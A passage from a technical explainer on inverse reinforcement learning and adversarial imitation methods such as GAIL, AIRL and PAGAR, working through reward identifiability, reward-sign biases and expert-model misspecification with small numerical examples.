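where $s$ is the current state and $s'$ the next one. The first network, $g$, gives a reward for being in a state. The second, $h$, represents how promising each state is for the future. For a robot heading to a charging dock, $g$ would be high at the dock and $h$ would rise square by square towards it. After training, the developer keeps $g$ and discards $h$. In some tasks, $g$ is provably the true reward plus a constant.

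They tested the split by learning a reward in one setting and training a new policy on it in another. In the first test, they moved the walls of a small maze. Policies trained on $g$ consistently reached the goal, while policies trained on the unsplit reward headed along the old route, which was now blocked. In the second, they learned a reward from a simulated four-legged robot running forwards, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on $g$ turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the two remaining legs. A useful part of the goal had carried over, but far from all of it. This policy scored 130, compared with −59 for the policy that GAIL had learned for the undamaged robot and 316 for a policy trained on the true reward.

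Restricting $g$ to states can also reduce performance on the original task. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the restricted version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the version that also used actions and 1,811 for the expert. Without the restriction, AIRL and GAIL performed about equally well on standard tasks, so a developer who wants only a policy has little reason to prefer AIRL. Orsini and colleagues found that building the learner's probability into the classifier made performance considerably worse, mainly with a learning algorithm that reuses old attempts. They point out that Fu and colleagues added it to recover a transferable reward, which the Orsini study did not measure.

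AIRL is also unstable to train, like other adversarial methods. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, adapted it to games and found that the basic version never beat random play on Atari. The classifier trained on about a thousand recent steps at a time and overfitted to them. The reward also changed whenever the classifier did, but the learner's estimates of future reward were based on earlier versions of the classifier. When they kept the reward's average and spread constant and trained the classifier on more attempts, the learner came close to expert level in a simple catching game. In the racing game Enduro it scored some points, but the expert scored over 400. These results are old, but the reward still changes during training in any method that retrains the classifier alongside the learner.

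### Turning D into a reward

Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into the reward the learner maximizes. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write them as functions of the log-odds, here called ℓ. The table applies some of them to the first learner in the example.

| Reward | Possible values | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
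| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | always positive | 1.61 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| log D | always negative | −0.22 | −1.10 | −2.40 |
| ℓ, used in AIRL | positive or negative | 1.39 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| −ℓ·e^ℓ, used in FAIRL | at most 0.37, no lower limit | −5.55 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| D itself | between 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.09 |

Each formula corresponds to a different measure of the distance between learner and experts. The log-odds are the easiest to interpret. Averaged over the learner's own answers, they equal

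$$\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{p_E(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_E),$$

which is −1.08 for the first learner and reaches its maximum of zero when the learner matches the experts. This is the KL penalty from language model training, with the experts in place of the frozen reference model. Nobody can compute an expert's probability of writing a particular answer, but the classifier can estimate the ratio from examples.

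The FAIRL variant heavily penalizes the learner for outputs the experts produce much more often than the learner does. Its proponents argue that this makes the learner spread out and then close in on the experts' behaviour from outside. In the example, FAIRL gives the lowest reward to the experts' favourite answer. It did much worse than the other formulas in the initial experiments of Orsini and colleagues, and poorly in those of Chirra and colleagues, who blame the exponential term.

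Damani and colleagues use D itself as the reward, partly because a bounded reward makes training steadier. Chirra and colleagues also found a bounded reward, by having a language model propose and recombine about 200 formulas. The best one, ½·D·(1 + tanh ℓ), stays between 0 and 1 and falls to nearly 0 for behaviour typical of a random policy. At ℓ = −1.8 it gives 0.004, while GAIL's formula gives 0.15. It scored 12.5% higher than GAIL on the game used for the search, and it did well on other games and robot tasks. But it doesn't correspond to any of the standard distance measures, so the usual theoretical guarantees don't apply. It also outperformed GAIL under only three of the five methods the researchers tried for regularizing the classifier.

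### Rewards for lasting longer or stopping sooner

When attempts can vary in length, the sign of the reward also matters, because a learner that receives a positive reward at every step can increase its return by taking more steps.

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from start to midpoint to goal. The learner goes from the midpoint back to the start once before finishing, so it takes four steps instead of two. The expert never steps back, so the best classifier gives that step D = 0. The step from start to midpoint makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's, so D = 0.5. The final step makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, so D = 2/3. Under −log(1 − D), the reward is 0 for the step back, 0.69 for the step from start to midpoint and 1.10 for the final step. With γ = 0.99, the expert's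 route returns 1.78 and the detour returns 2.44. The detour returns more because this reward can't go below zero, so the learner isn't penalized for stepping back and is rewarded again for repeating the first step.

An always-negative reward has the opposite fault. Suppose a simulated robot walks exactly as the expert does, so that D is 0.5 at every step. Under log D, the reward for each step is −0.69, and a 100-step walk returns about −69. If the robot falls over immediately and the attempt ends there, it receives the penalty for only one step. Even if D for that step is 0.001, the return is −6.9, a tenth of the penalty for perfect imitation. The log-odds can be positive or negative, but early in training the classifier easily recognizes the learner's attempts, so most rewards are negative and the learner again gains by ending early. Chirra and colleagues suggest that this is why the log-odds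 did badly on their games.

Kostrikov and colleagues measured how well a robot can learn from the sign of the reward alone. On a task where a one-legged robot has to keep hopping, they replaced the classifier with a constant D of 0.5 and used no demonstrations. GAIL's formula then gives a reward of 0.69 for every step, whatever the robot does. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning. A good result on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about experts. The same formula failed completely when a robot arm had to reach a block as fast as possible, despite 600 human demonstrations.

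They fix this by adding an artificial state that follows the end of every attempt and lasts forever. The classifier scores this state like any other. All attempts then effectively have the same length, and the classifier also judges whether an expert would have finished by now. Orsini and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis on five tasks where better attempts last longer. Without the added state, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas, but it lost that advantage when the state was added.

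Once that bias was gone, the log-odds worked best with demonstrations from trained policies, and −log(1 − D) worked best with demonstrations from people. Orsini and colleagues suspect that this is because a learner can't always match a person exactly. For instance, their human demonstrators could stop whenever they liked, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. The log-odds impose an unlimited penalty for anything the experts never do, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's −log(1 − D) is bounded. The finding is tentative because they had human data for only two tasks, but nearly all the other comparisons in this literature use demonstrations from trained policies.

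The same arithmetic applies to language models when a classifier scores each step of an answer and training adds up the scores. An always-positive reward favours extra steps, and an always-negative one favours stopping early. This bias does not arise when the classifier gives the whole answer a single score, as in Damani and colleagues' system, because every attempt receives exactly one reward.

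## Why demonstrations never settle on one reward

Even if researchers knew the experts' policy exactly, many different rewards would explain it equally well, so more demonstrations improve the estimate of the policy without singling out one reward. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this problem partial identifiability in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Developers can often ignore it and use any reward that fits if they only want to train a policy for the same task. But if they want to score outputs, they need to know which properties of the score are the same in every fitting reward, because the demonstrations support only those properties.

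### Changes that leave the ranking of policies alone

Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so the policies keep their order. The same goes for any other positive multiple.

A second change, *potential shaping*, is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced it in 1999. It starts from a *potential* Φ, which can be any function that gives each state a number. The new reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ is

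$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The proof that this changes nothing is short. Over an attempt that passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2$ and so on, the extra terms add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The second term in each bracket cancels the first term in the bracket before it, and the discount shrinks whatever is left at the far end to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. It depends on where the attempt starts and not on what the learner does, so every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount. (If attempts can end, the potential of the final state must be zero.)

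The robot in the four-square corridor shows how different two such rewards can look. Its original reward was 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9. If we shape this reward using the return the robot can still collect from each square as that square's potential (0.81, 0.9, 1 and, at the dock, 0), every step to the right earns 0, including the last one. A step to the left earns −0.17 from square two and −0.19 from square three. The best policy is still to walk to the dock, but someone who saw only the shaped reward might conclude that the designer cared about not moving left and had no interest in the dock.

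Adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which every state has the same potential. It is harmless only if all attempts last equally long. Otherwise it favors longer or shorter attempts depending on the constant's sign, which is also why the sign of GAIL's reward mattered.

Skalse and Abate add a third change, S′-redistribution, which moves reward among the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 can become 3 and −1. A transition that never happens can have any reward. They prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

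### What each kind of expert reveals

How much a researcher can infer about the reward also depends on how the experts choose their actions. Skalse and Abate analyze the three standard models. An optimal expert takes only the best actions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the best expected return after that action and β sets how consistent the expert is. A maximum entropy expert maximizes reward plus an entropy bonus.

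| Change to the reward | Ranking of policies | Behaviour of an optimal expert | Behaviour of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same | Same | Different |
| Potential shaping | Same | Same | Same |
| Redistribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Make inferior actions more or less inferior | Can differ | Same | Different |

Scaling the reward changes how the second and third kinds of expert behave, because larger gaps in reward make their choices more consistent. If the rewards in the three-answer example doubled, the experts would write A about 96% of the time instead of 80%. So a researcher who knows how noisy the experts are can work out the scale of the reward from their behaviour. Otherwise, the researcher can't tell careless experts with strong preferences from careful experts with weak ones.

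Optimal experts reveal much less about the reward. If they always write A, their demonstrations don't show whether B is better than C. If an expert has two equally good options but only ever uses one, the demonstrations don't show that the other is as good.

For Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy experts, every reward that fits the demonstrations ranks all policies in the same order. This result strongly supports learned rewards, but it holds only if the model of the expert is right and the environment stays the same.

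Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set of fitting rewards for maximum entropy experts with one formula. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. Exactly one reward then explains the experts' policy π and makes $v(s)$ the value of each state:

$$r(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

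Here λ is the weight of the entropy bonus and $T$ gives the probability of each next state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The experts' action probabilities supply only $n(k-1)$ independent facts, because they must add up to 1 in every state. That leaves $n$ free numbers, one for each state. Setting them all to zero gives the logarithm of the experts' probabilities, which is what AIRL's unsplit network learns. According to Cao and colleagues, the gap exists because behaviour shows how good an action is overall, but not how much of the benefit is immediate and how much comes later.

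### The missing pass mark

When the whole answer is one action, the formula becomes simpler. The state is the prompt $x$, and nothing follows the answer $y$, so

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\pi_E(y \mid x) + v(x),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the experts' policy. The free number is now a constant for each prompt. In the three-answer example, the fitted rewards were 0, −1.67 and −2.77. Rewards of 10, 8.33 and 7.23 predict exactly the same choices, and so do −10, −11.67 and −12.77.

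A second prompt calls for a proof that none of the experts can complete. Their usual answer, which they write 80% of the time, has a gap in it, and they write two worse attempts 15% and 5% of the time. These percentages match those for the first prompt, so the differences in reward match too. Someone who sets the top answer's reward to 0 on each prompt and accepts anything above −1 will accept a complete answer to the first prompt and a broken proof for the second. Subtracting 5 from every reward for the second prompt would lead them to reject the broken proof, but the rewards would fit the demonstrations equally well. The demonstrations therefore determine how the answers to each prompt rank, but not a pass mark that holds across prompts.

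Choosing the constants by convention doesn't solve this. A natural choice is the unadjusted logarithm of the experts' probability. But if a prompt has a million equally good essays as answers, each scores about −13.8, while answer C, which is missing a step, scores −3.0 on its own prompt. Any pass mark low enough to accept the essays also accepts C. Setting the best answer to 0 on every prompt avoids that error, but it assumes that the best answer is always acceptable, which is false for the proof.

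A neural network that reads the prompt and the answer together will produce some constant for each prompt, which makes its scores look comparable across prompts. But these constants don't affect the probability of the demonstrations, so the network's starting weights, its design and the details of training determine them.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves that no number of experts can identify the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the rest and of anything the expert does. If the reward included a bonus of 5 for every sunny day, no policy could collect more of that bonus than another, so no behaviour could reveal it. The same applies to prompts when the next prompt doesn't depend on how the model answered the last one.

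The classifier's output D is above 0.5 when experts produce an output more often than the current learner does, so 0.5 is not a pass mark that separates expert from inferior work. Even this comparison with the learner depends on training the classifier on equal numbers of expert and learner outputs. With three learner outputs for every expert one, the boundary would be at 0.25. With the classifier trained against the learner that almost always wrote A, a pass mark of 0.5 would have rejected A and accepted C, the answer with a missing step.

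The experts' probabilities for a prompt add up to 1, and so do the learner's. Unless the two match exactly, the experts must write some answer more often than the learner does, and the best classifier scores that answer above 0.5. With 0.5 as the pass mark, some answer therefore passes on every prompt, including the one with the impossible proof. To set a real pass mark, a developer needs other evidence, such as experts' decisions to accept or reject particular answers.

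### Two rewards that part company

Two rewards that lead to the same behavior in one environment can lead to different behavior in another. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which we can picture as a hall and two rooms. In the hall, button *a* sends a robot to room A and button *b* sends it to room B. From either room, the robot returns to the hall. The true reward is 1 for each return from room A and −1 for each return from room B, so the robot keeps pressing *a*.

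A second reward gives 1 for pressing *a*, −1 for pressing *b* and nothing for returning. It is the first reward after shaping, with potentials of 0 for the hall, 1 for room A and −1 for room B, and no discount, so it leads to the same behaviour. Then somebody swaps the wires, so that *a* leads to room B. A robot trained on the true reward switches to *b* and earns 10 in ten trips, while one trained on the second reward keeps pressing *a* and loses 10 by the true reward.

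The second reward would still have worked after the swap if it had been for arriving in room A instead of for pressing the button. But *a* always led to room A while the experts were being recorded, so the demonstrations can't distinguish the two rewards. A coding agent could have the same problem if its learned reward was for running a certain command and an update then changed what the command did.

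Skalse and Abate prove that, for all three models of the expert, if the new environment's transition probabilities differ at all from the old ones, some rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well have different optimal policies in the new environment. On their 0-to-1 scale of distance between rewards, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be 1 apart.

A tiny change in transition probabilities can do great damage because redistribution has no upper limit. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Adding 1,000 to the reward for the first state and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for the second leaves the average reward unchanged. If the probability of the first state then rises to 51%, the average goes up by 20, which could easily make a poor action look best. Changing the discount does similar harm, because the terms in potential shaping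 cancel only at the discount they were built for.

These are worst cases. The theorems prove that some fitting reward fails, not that a particular algorithm will choose it.

### When AIRL recovers the true reward

AIRL tries to prevent such failures by splitting its network into a reward $g$ and a shaping term $h$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant if training finds the best classifier and four conditions hold:

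- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The developer restricts $g$ to depend only on the state.
- Each action has one certain result.
- Every state is *linked* to every other. Two states are linked if the learner can reach both of them in one step from some state, and links can form chains.

The restriction to states excludes the misleading reward in the button example, because a reward for being in the hall is the same whichever button is pressed. Fu and colleagues also prove a converse, that a reward must depend only on the state if it gives the right policy under every possible change to the transitions.

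The corridor shows why the links matter. Suppose the robot has to move to a neighbouring square at every step, so it alternates between odd and even squares. Adding a reward of −1 for each step from an odd square and 0.9 for each step from an even one then leaves its behaviour unchanged. The added reward is shaping with a potential of 1 on odd squares and 0 on even ones, yet it depends only on the state. If the robot later becomes able to stand still, it can stay on square two and collect 0.9 at every step, for a return of 9, while walking to the dock from there returns only 0.9. Had the robot been able to stand still during the demonstrations, all the squares would have been linked and the proof would have excluded this reward.

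In small random environments with 16 states, the state-only version of AIRL recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it was optimal after the transitions changed. When the learned reward also used actions, the policy did only slightly better than random behaviour. In the maze with moved walls, the state-only reward led to a score of −8.8, close to the −8.5 achieved with the true reward.

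Language models don't meet these conditions. If a whole answer is one action, a state-only reward depends only on the prompt and gives every answer the same score. If each token is an action, a state-only reward can score the text so far. But each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so texts of different lengths are never linked. A reward trained this way may still be useful for text, but the proof doesn't cover it.

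### More environments and fewer candidates

Demonstrations in one environment are consistent with many rewards, but Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The experts must share the same reward but act in different environments or discount the future differently. Each expert's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains that expert's unknown state values. Setting the two formulas equal produces one equation for each state and action. If the environments or discount rates differ enough, these equations determine the values, and therefore the reward, up to a constant. For example, a patient expert and an impatient one weigh the same immediate rewards against the future differently, which helps to separate immediate reward from future value.

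Rolland and colleagues give a test for "differ enough". With $n$ states, the two experts have $2n$ unknown values, and the reward can be recovered up to a constant exactly when the matrix of the equations has rank $2n-1$. All 100 of their random environments, with 18 states and 5 actions, passed the test. In a grid of 100 squares, raising the chance that a random move replaced the intended one from 20% to 40% was enough. Changing only the discount also worked.

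A single expert who faces a deadline can sometimes replace two experts, because the expert's choices change as time runs out. But Cao and colleagues show that this requires every state to be reachable after the same number of steps. Text doesn't meet this condition because it gets longer with each token.

All these results assume that the experts follow the maximum entropy model and share one reward. Simulated experts can meet both requirements, but two people who differ in patience probably also differ in taste, so they would not share one reward. Also, if the environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the experts' policies become large errors in the reward.

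Full recovery isn't always necessary. In one test by Rolland and colleagues, a wind that the agent couldn't influence pushed it around a grid, so no number of experts could identify the reward. But the reward recovered from four experts in different winds produced the optimal policy in winds that none of them had faced, and a fifth expert added nothing. Rolland and colleagues also prove that a reward is guaranteed to transfer to a new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. This is a reason to collect demonstrations in more varied circumstances rather than just more demonstrations.

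Another approach is to restrict the form the reward can take. Rolland and colleagues tested this on a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With an unrestricted reward and two environments, the equations had rank 552, below the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, existing capital and new investment), they recovered it exactly, including the constant.

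Making an answer's reward depend only on its unneeded paragraphs and missing steps partly solves the problem of the missing pass mark. A flawless answer then scores 0 on every prompt, and the gap in the broken proof lowers its score by 2.77, as it would on any other prompt. This makes scores comparable across prompts, but it relies on the researcher's assumption that nothing else matters, which the demonstrations can't confirm. Someone must still decide how many faults to tolerate, since the collection contains no answers that an expert rejected.

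### Training against every reward that fits

A developer can train a policy to do reasonably well under all the plausible rewards instead of choosing one. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) proposes a method of this kind called PAGAR (Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward). Its candidates are all the rewards under which the best policy beats the experts by no more than a set margin. PAGAR trains two policies, a protagonist that the developer keeps and an antagonist that learns to score as highly as possible under the current reward. It then searches for the candidate reward that puts the protagonist furthest behind the antagonist, and trains the protagonist to reduce that gap, which is called its *regret*.

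Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable for the task if some candidate ranks every acceptable policy above every unacceptable one, all such candidates closely match the task's own ordering among high-scoring policies, and a single policy has low regret under all the candidates. The last condition fails in the button example if the candidates are the two rewards described there. After the swap, one reward is higher for pressing *a* and the other is higher for pressing *b*, so the policy with the smallest worst-case regret presses each button half the time and earns nothing on average.

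A developer who doesn't know which policies are acceptable can't check these conditions. Zhou and Li expect the conditions to hold more often in tasks with a clear success or failure, and suggest adjusting the margin by trial and error.

PAGAR did better than GAIL and two later imitation methods in simulated mazes where the agent sees only a small area ahead. Each method received ten demonstrations from one type of maze and trained policies in three other types. PAGAR also learned from a single demonstration with much less practice than the method it was built on. The gains were smaller when PAGAR was added to an existing method for simulated robots that learn only from recorded data. Average scores rose from 81 to 93 on Half-Cheetah, from 113 to 121 on a four-legged robot and from 107 to 111 on a hopping one, and stayed at 108 on a walking one. The Half-Cheetah gain is the largest but also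 the least certain, because each average comes from four runs and the scores without PAGAR had a spread of about 18 points.

PAGAR deals with ambiguity by producing a policy that depends less on which candidate reward is right, but it doesn't set a passing score. The regret it uses is the difference between two policies' returns under the same reward, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the regret.

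## What happens when the model of the expert is wrong

A learned reward is only sure to rank policies correctly if the experts choose in the way the inference method assumes. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between that assumption and how experts really choose. No simple formula describes human experts exactly, so the important question is how much a given mismatch distorts the reward.

Most methods assume that experts are optimal, Boltzmann-rational (also called noisily rational) or maximum entropy. The last two can behave differently, because a Boltzmann-rational expert judges each action as if every later choice would be perfect, while a maximum entropy expert also values having many options later. For example, one path might lead to a single result worth 1, and another to a choice among three results worth 0.5 each. With the noise set to 1, the Boltzmann-rational expert takes the first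 path 62% of the time. The maximum entropy expert adds a bonus of ln 3 (about 1.10) to the second path for its three options, so it takes the first path only 35% of the time.

In all three models, any mistakes are random, and worse mistakes are rarer. Human mistakes, however, follow patterns. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline, having underestimated the work. A noisily rational model cannot represent that error, so under it the student either wanted to lose sleep and miss the deadline or had bad luck. People also have short horizons. Many would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. Others act on false beliefs. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in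 *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, cite evidence that people underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over random events.

Experts may also know something the learner doesn't. A programmer who leaves an ugly workaround in place because a customer depends on it will seem to like ugly code. Experts may also be unaware of an option. If none of the programmers has heard of a certain library function, they will all write ten lines to do its job, and the method will infer that they rejected the function. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman, Shah and Dragan found this last error catastrophic in some cases. More demonstrations don't help when experts share a mistake, because they only measure the mistake more precisely.

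### A habit that looks like a preference

In the three-answer example, experts write A 80% of the time, B (which is padded) 15% of the time, and C (which leaves out a step) 5% of the time. B's fitted reward (−1.67) is higher than C's (−2.77) only because experts write B more often.

Suppose that most of the padding is habit. In 14% of cases, the experts add the paragraph without thinking and would cut it if they reread the answer. In the other 86%, they choose noisily according to their real preferences. They write B deliberately in only 1% of all cases, so its true reward relative to A is ln(0.01/0.80) = −4.38, while C's is still −2.77. The experts would rather leave out a step than pad the answer, which is the reverse of the inferred ranking.

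A developer who accepts any answer scoring above −2 will therefore accept B and reject C, although the experts object more to B. The error also affects answers nobody has written yet, because the fitted model applies the same weight for an unneeded paragraph to every answer, and that weight is too small. An answer with two unneeded paragraphs scores −3.35 under the fitted model but would score −8.76 under the experts' real preferences.

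A classifier trained on the demonstrations also learns to reward padding. The best classifier against the learner that almost always wrote A, the unpadded answer, scored B, the padded one, well above A. Training on those scores would reward that learner for padding its answers again.

### Any reward can explain any behaviour

The habit is one of many alternative explanations of the experts' percentages. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, even to an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation.

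1. Behaviour comes from a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into actions. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and irrationality. If $R$ is the reward, $p$ the planner and π the behaviour, then $p(R) = \pi$.
2. For every reward, some planner produces the observed behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.
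3. Scientists usually deal with such excess freedom by preferring simple explanations. Here, the simplicity of a planner–reward pair is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.
4. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, since applying the planner to the reward gives the behaviour. Some absurd pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that only looks one step ahead with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does.
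5. Reversing the signs of a pair, so that the planner pursues the opposite of its reward and the reward is −R, gives the same behaviour. The program needs only a few more symbols, so simplicity can't separate a person's reward from its exact opposite.
6. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must describe each bias in detail and the behaviour doesn't determine those details.

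For the last step, they point to an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner has to specify how much of each price was due to bias. They also note that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

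The table applies the argument to the three answers. All four explanations predict shares of exactly 80%, 15% and 5%.

| Explanation of the experts | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C | Best answer under this reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational | 0 | −1.67 | −2.77 | A |
| Noisily rational, with a habit of padding | 0 | −4.38 | −2.77 | A |
| Noisily anti-rational, writing worse answers more often | 0 | 1.67 | 2.77 | C |
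| Indifferent to any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | Any |

Watching experts in several environments can narrow down the reward when the expert model is right. It need not help when the model is wrong, because a planner can ignore the reward in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's shortfall at least half the largest possible.

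The sixth step is the weakest because it is a conjecture. If it is false, the sensible pair is about as simple as the absurd ones, and the outcome depends on small differences in program length. Those differences depend on the programming language, and a contrived language could make any pair the shortest. The fifth step doesn't rely on the conjecture, so the reversed pair remains a rival in any reasonable language.

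### What modest assumptions can rule out

One reply is that nobody believes programmers are trying to write bad patches. People judge each other's aims and mistakes all the time and often agree, so a few modest assumptions might be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann hope so too. They call these assumptions normative because they define what counts as roughly rational, and they claim only that the assumptions can't come from observing behaviour.

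Shah and colleagues suggest assuming that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. This alone doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they also assume either that people plan close to optimally or that researchers already know what people want in some of the tasks.

Assuming that experts are close to optimal rules out the last two rows of the table. It can't decide between the first two, because in both the experts have sensible aims and write the best answer 80% of the time. These two rows rank B and C in opposite orders, so anyone using the learned reward as a check needs to know which is right, although a developer who wants to train a learner to write A may not care.

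In a 2015 essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the central difficulty is separating a person's aims from their mistakes. He sets aside practical obstacles by imagining unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The remaining task, which he calls the "easy goal inference problem", is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considers this problem far from solved.

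More data and better prediction don't solve this problem, because a perfect predictor of human behaviour also reproduces human mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour to drop, and more accurate prediction doesn't identify them. Christiano also doubts that listing all the ways people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing human behaviour in full. The question may not even have a well-defined answer.

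Christiano accepts that inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow domains, such as driving between two points, where people are nearly rational and a simple model of their errors is about right. Those conditions don't hold for designing a city or running a company. Fixing a small bug seems closer to driving, while designing a large software system seems closer to designing a city. A check on expert-like work doesn't need an error model if the aim is to match experts, but it does need one to catch mistakes that experts share.

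### How much error each model tolerates

The impossibility argument allows the model of the expert to be wrong in any way, but researchers have also studied how much damage a limited error can do. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give exact conditions for the learned reward to be equivalent to the true one. Equivalent can mean either that both rewards have the same best policies or that they rank all policies in the same order. If the assumed model would lead to an equivalent reward when it is right, then real experts must behave as the assumed kind of expert would under some reward equivalent to the true one for the result to hold when it is wrong.

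| Assumed expert | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None, and the ranking is uncertain even without errors |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if real experts sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong noise level |
| Maximum entropy | A wrong entropy weight, and others that have no simple description | Only a wrong entropy weight |

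The second row shows the effect of the padding habit. The experts still write A most often, so the learned reward still ranks A first. A learner trained on that reward alone will write A, so the habit does no harm there. But the learned reward may rank B and C in the wrong order, because the model of the expert is wrong about more than the noise level. Misspecification can therefore make a learned reward unreliable as a check even when the same reward trains a good policy.

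None of these guarantees holds if the discount factor or the transition probabilities are wrong. The 2023 conditions, however, treat a nearly perfect reward and a useless one as equally wrong, so they don't measure the size of the error. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. Two rewards are at distance 0 if they rank all policies alike, about 0.5 if their rankings are unrelated, and 1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The distance also limits the harm, because a learner that improves its score on one reward can lose on the other at most a fixed multiple of the distance, as a share of the range between the best and worst policies.

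The earlier condition also applies to Boltzmann-rational and maximum entropy experts. The learned reward is within ε of the true one exactly when real experts behave as the assumed type of expert would under some reward within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate then show that small mistakes in the model of the expert can easily break this condition.

The first kind of mistake is a slightly wrong prediction of behaviour. If A, B and C have rewards of 0.01, 0 and −0.01, noisily rational experts write them 33.7%, 33.3% and 33.0% of the time. Reversing the rewards reverses these percentages, so an error of less than one percentage point is enough to reverse the ranking. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, since adding 10 to all three makes them large without changing the percentages or the ranking.

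The second error is a wrong discount factor. For example, suppose an agent can finish a task directly or take a detour first, and the reward includes a bonus of 900 for starting the detour and a penalty of 1,000 one step later. For experts who discount by 0.9, these cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0. At 0.89, the detour gains 10. If the bonus and the penalty swap signs, experts who discount by 0.9 behave the same way, but at 0.89 the detour loses 10. A researcher who assumes 0.89 sees the same demonstrations in both cases and infers the same reward. The true rewards in two such cases can be almost 1 apart, so the inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them, however small the error in the discount factor is.

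The third error is a wrong belief about where actions lead. On a slippery floor, a step to the right might go straight right or along either rightward diagonal, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for any move to the right. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Under both, the matching moves to the left earn the same amounts with the sign reversed. A step to the right earns 1 on average under either reward, so the experts behave identically. But on a firm floor, where every step goes straight, going right earns more under the first reward and going left earns more under the second.

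When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, no later steps follow, so the second and third mistakes can't arise. They can arise when a learned reward scores each step a coding agent takes, and the first mistake can arise in both cases.

### Why experiments look better than the theorems

Hong and colleagues are more hopeful, although they also begin with a bad case. They prove that when actions are continuous, any set of demonstrations could come from someone who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very different from the inferred one, with a squared error in the parameters of more than half the largest possible value. They construct this person by raising the probability of only the recorded actions, in intervals so narrow that the overall behaviour hardly changes. Real biases are unlikely to affect only the actions that researchers record.

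They then prove that the error has a limit under an extra condition, strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it can't become attractive again as the parameter rises further. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Write $\theta^*$ for the true parameters, $\tilde\theta$ for the inferred ones, $\pi^*$ for the real behaviour and $\tilde\pi$ for the assumed behaviour. Then

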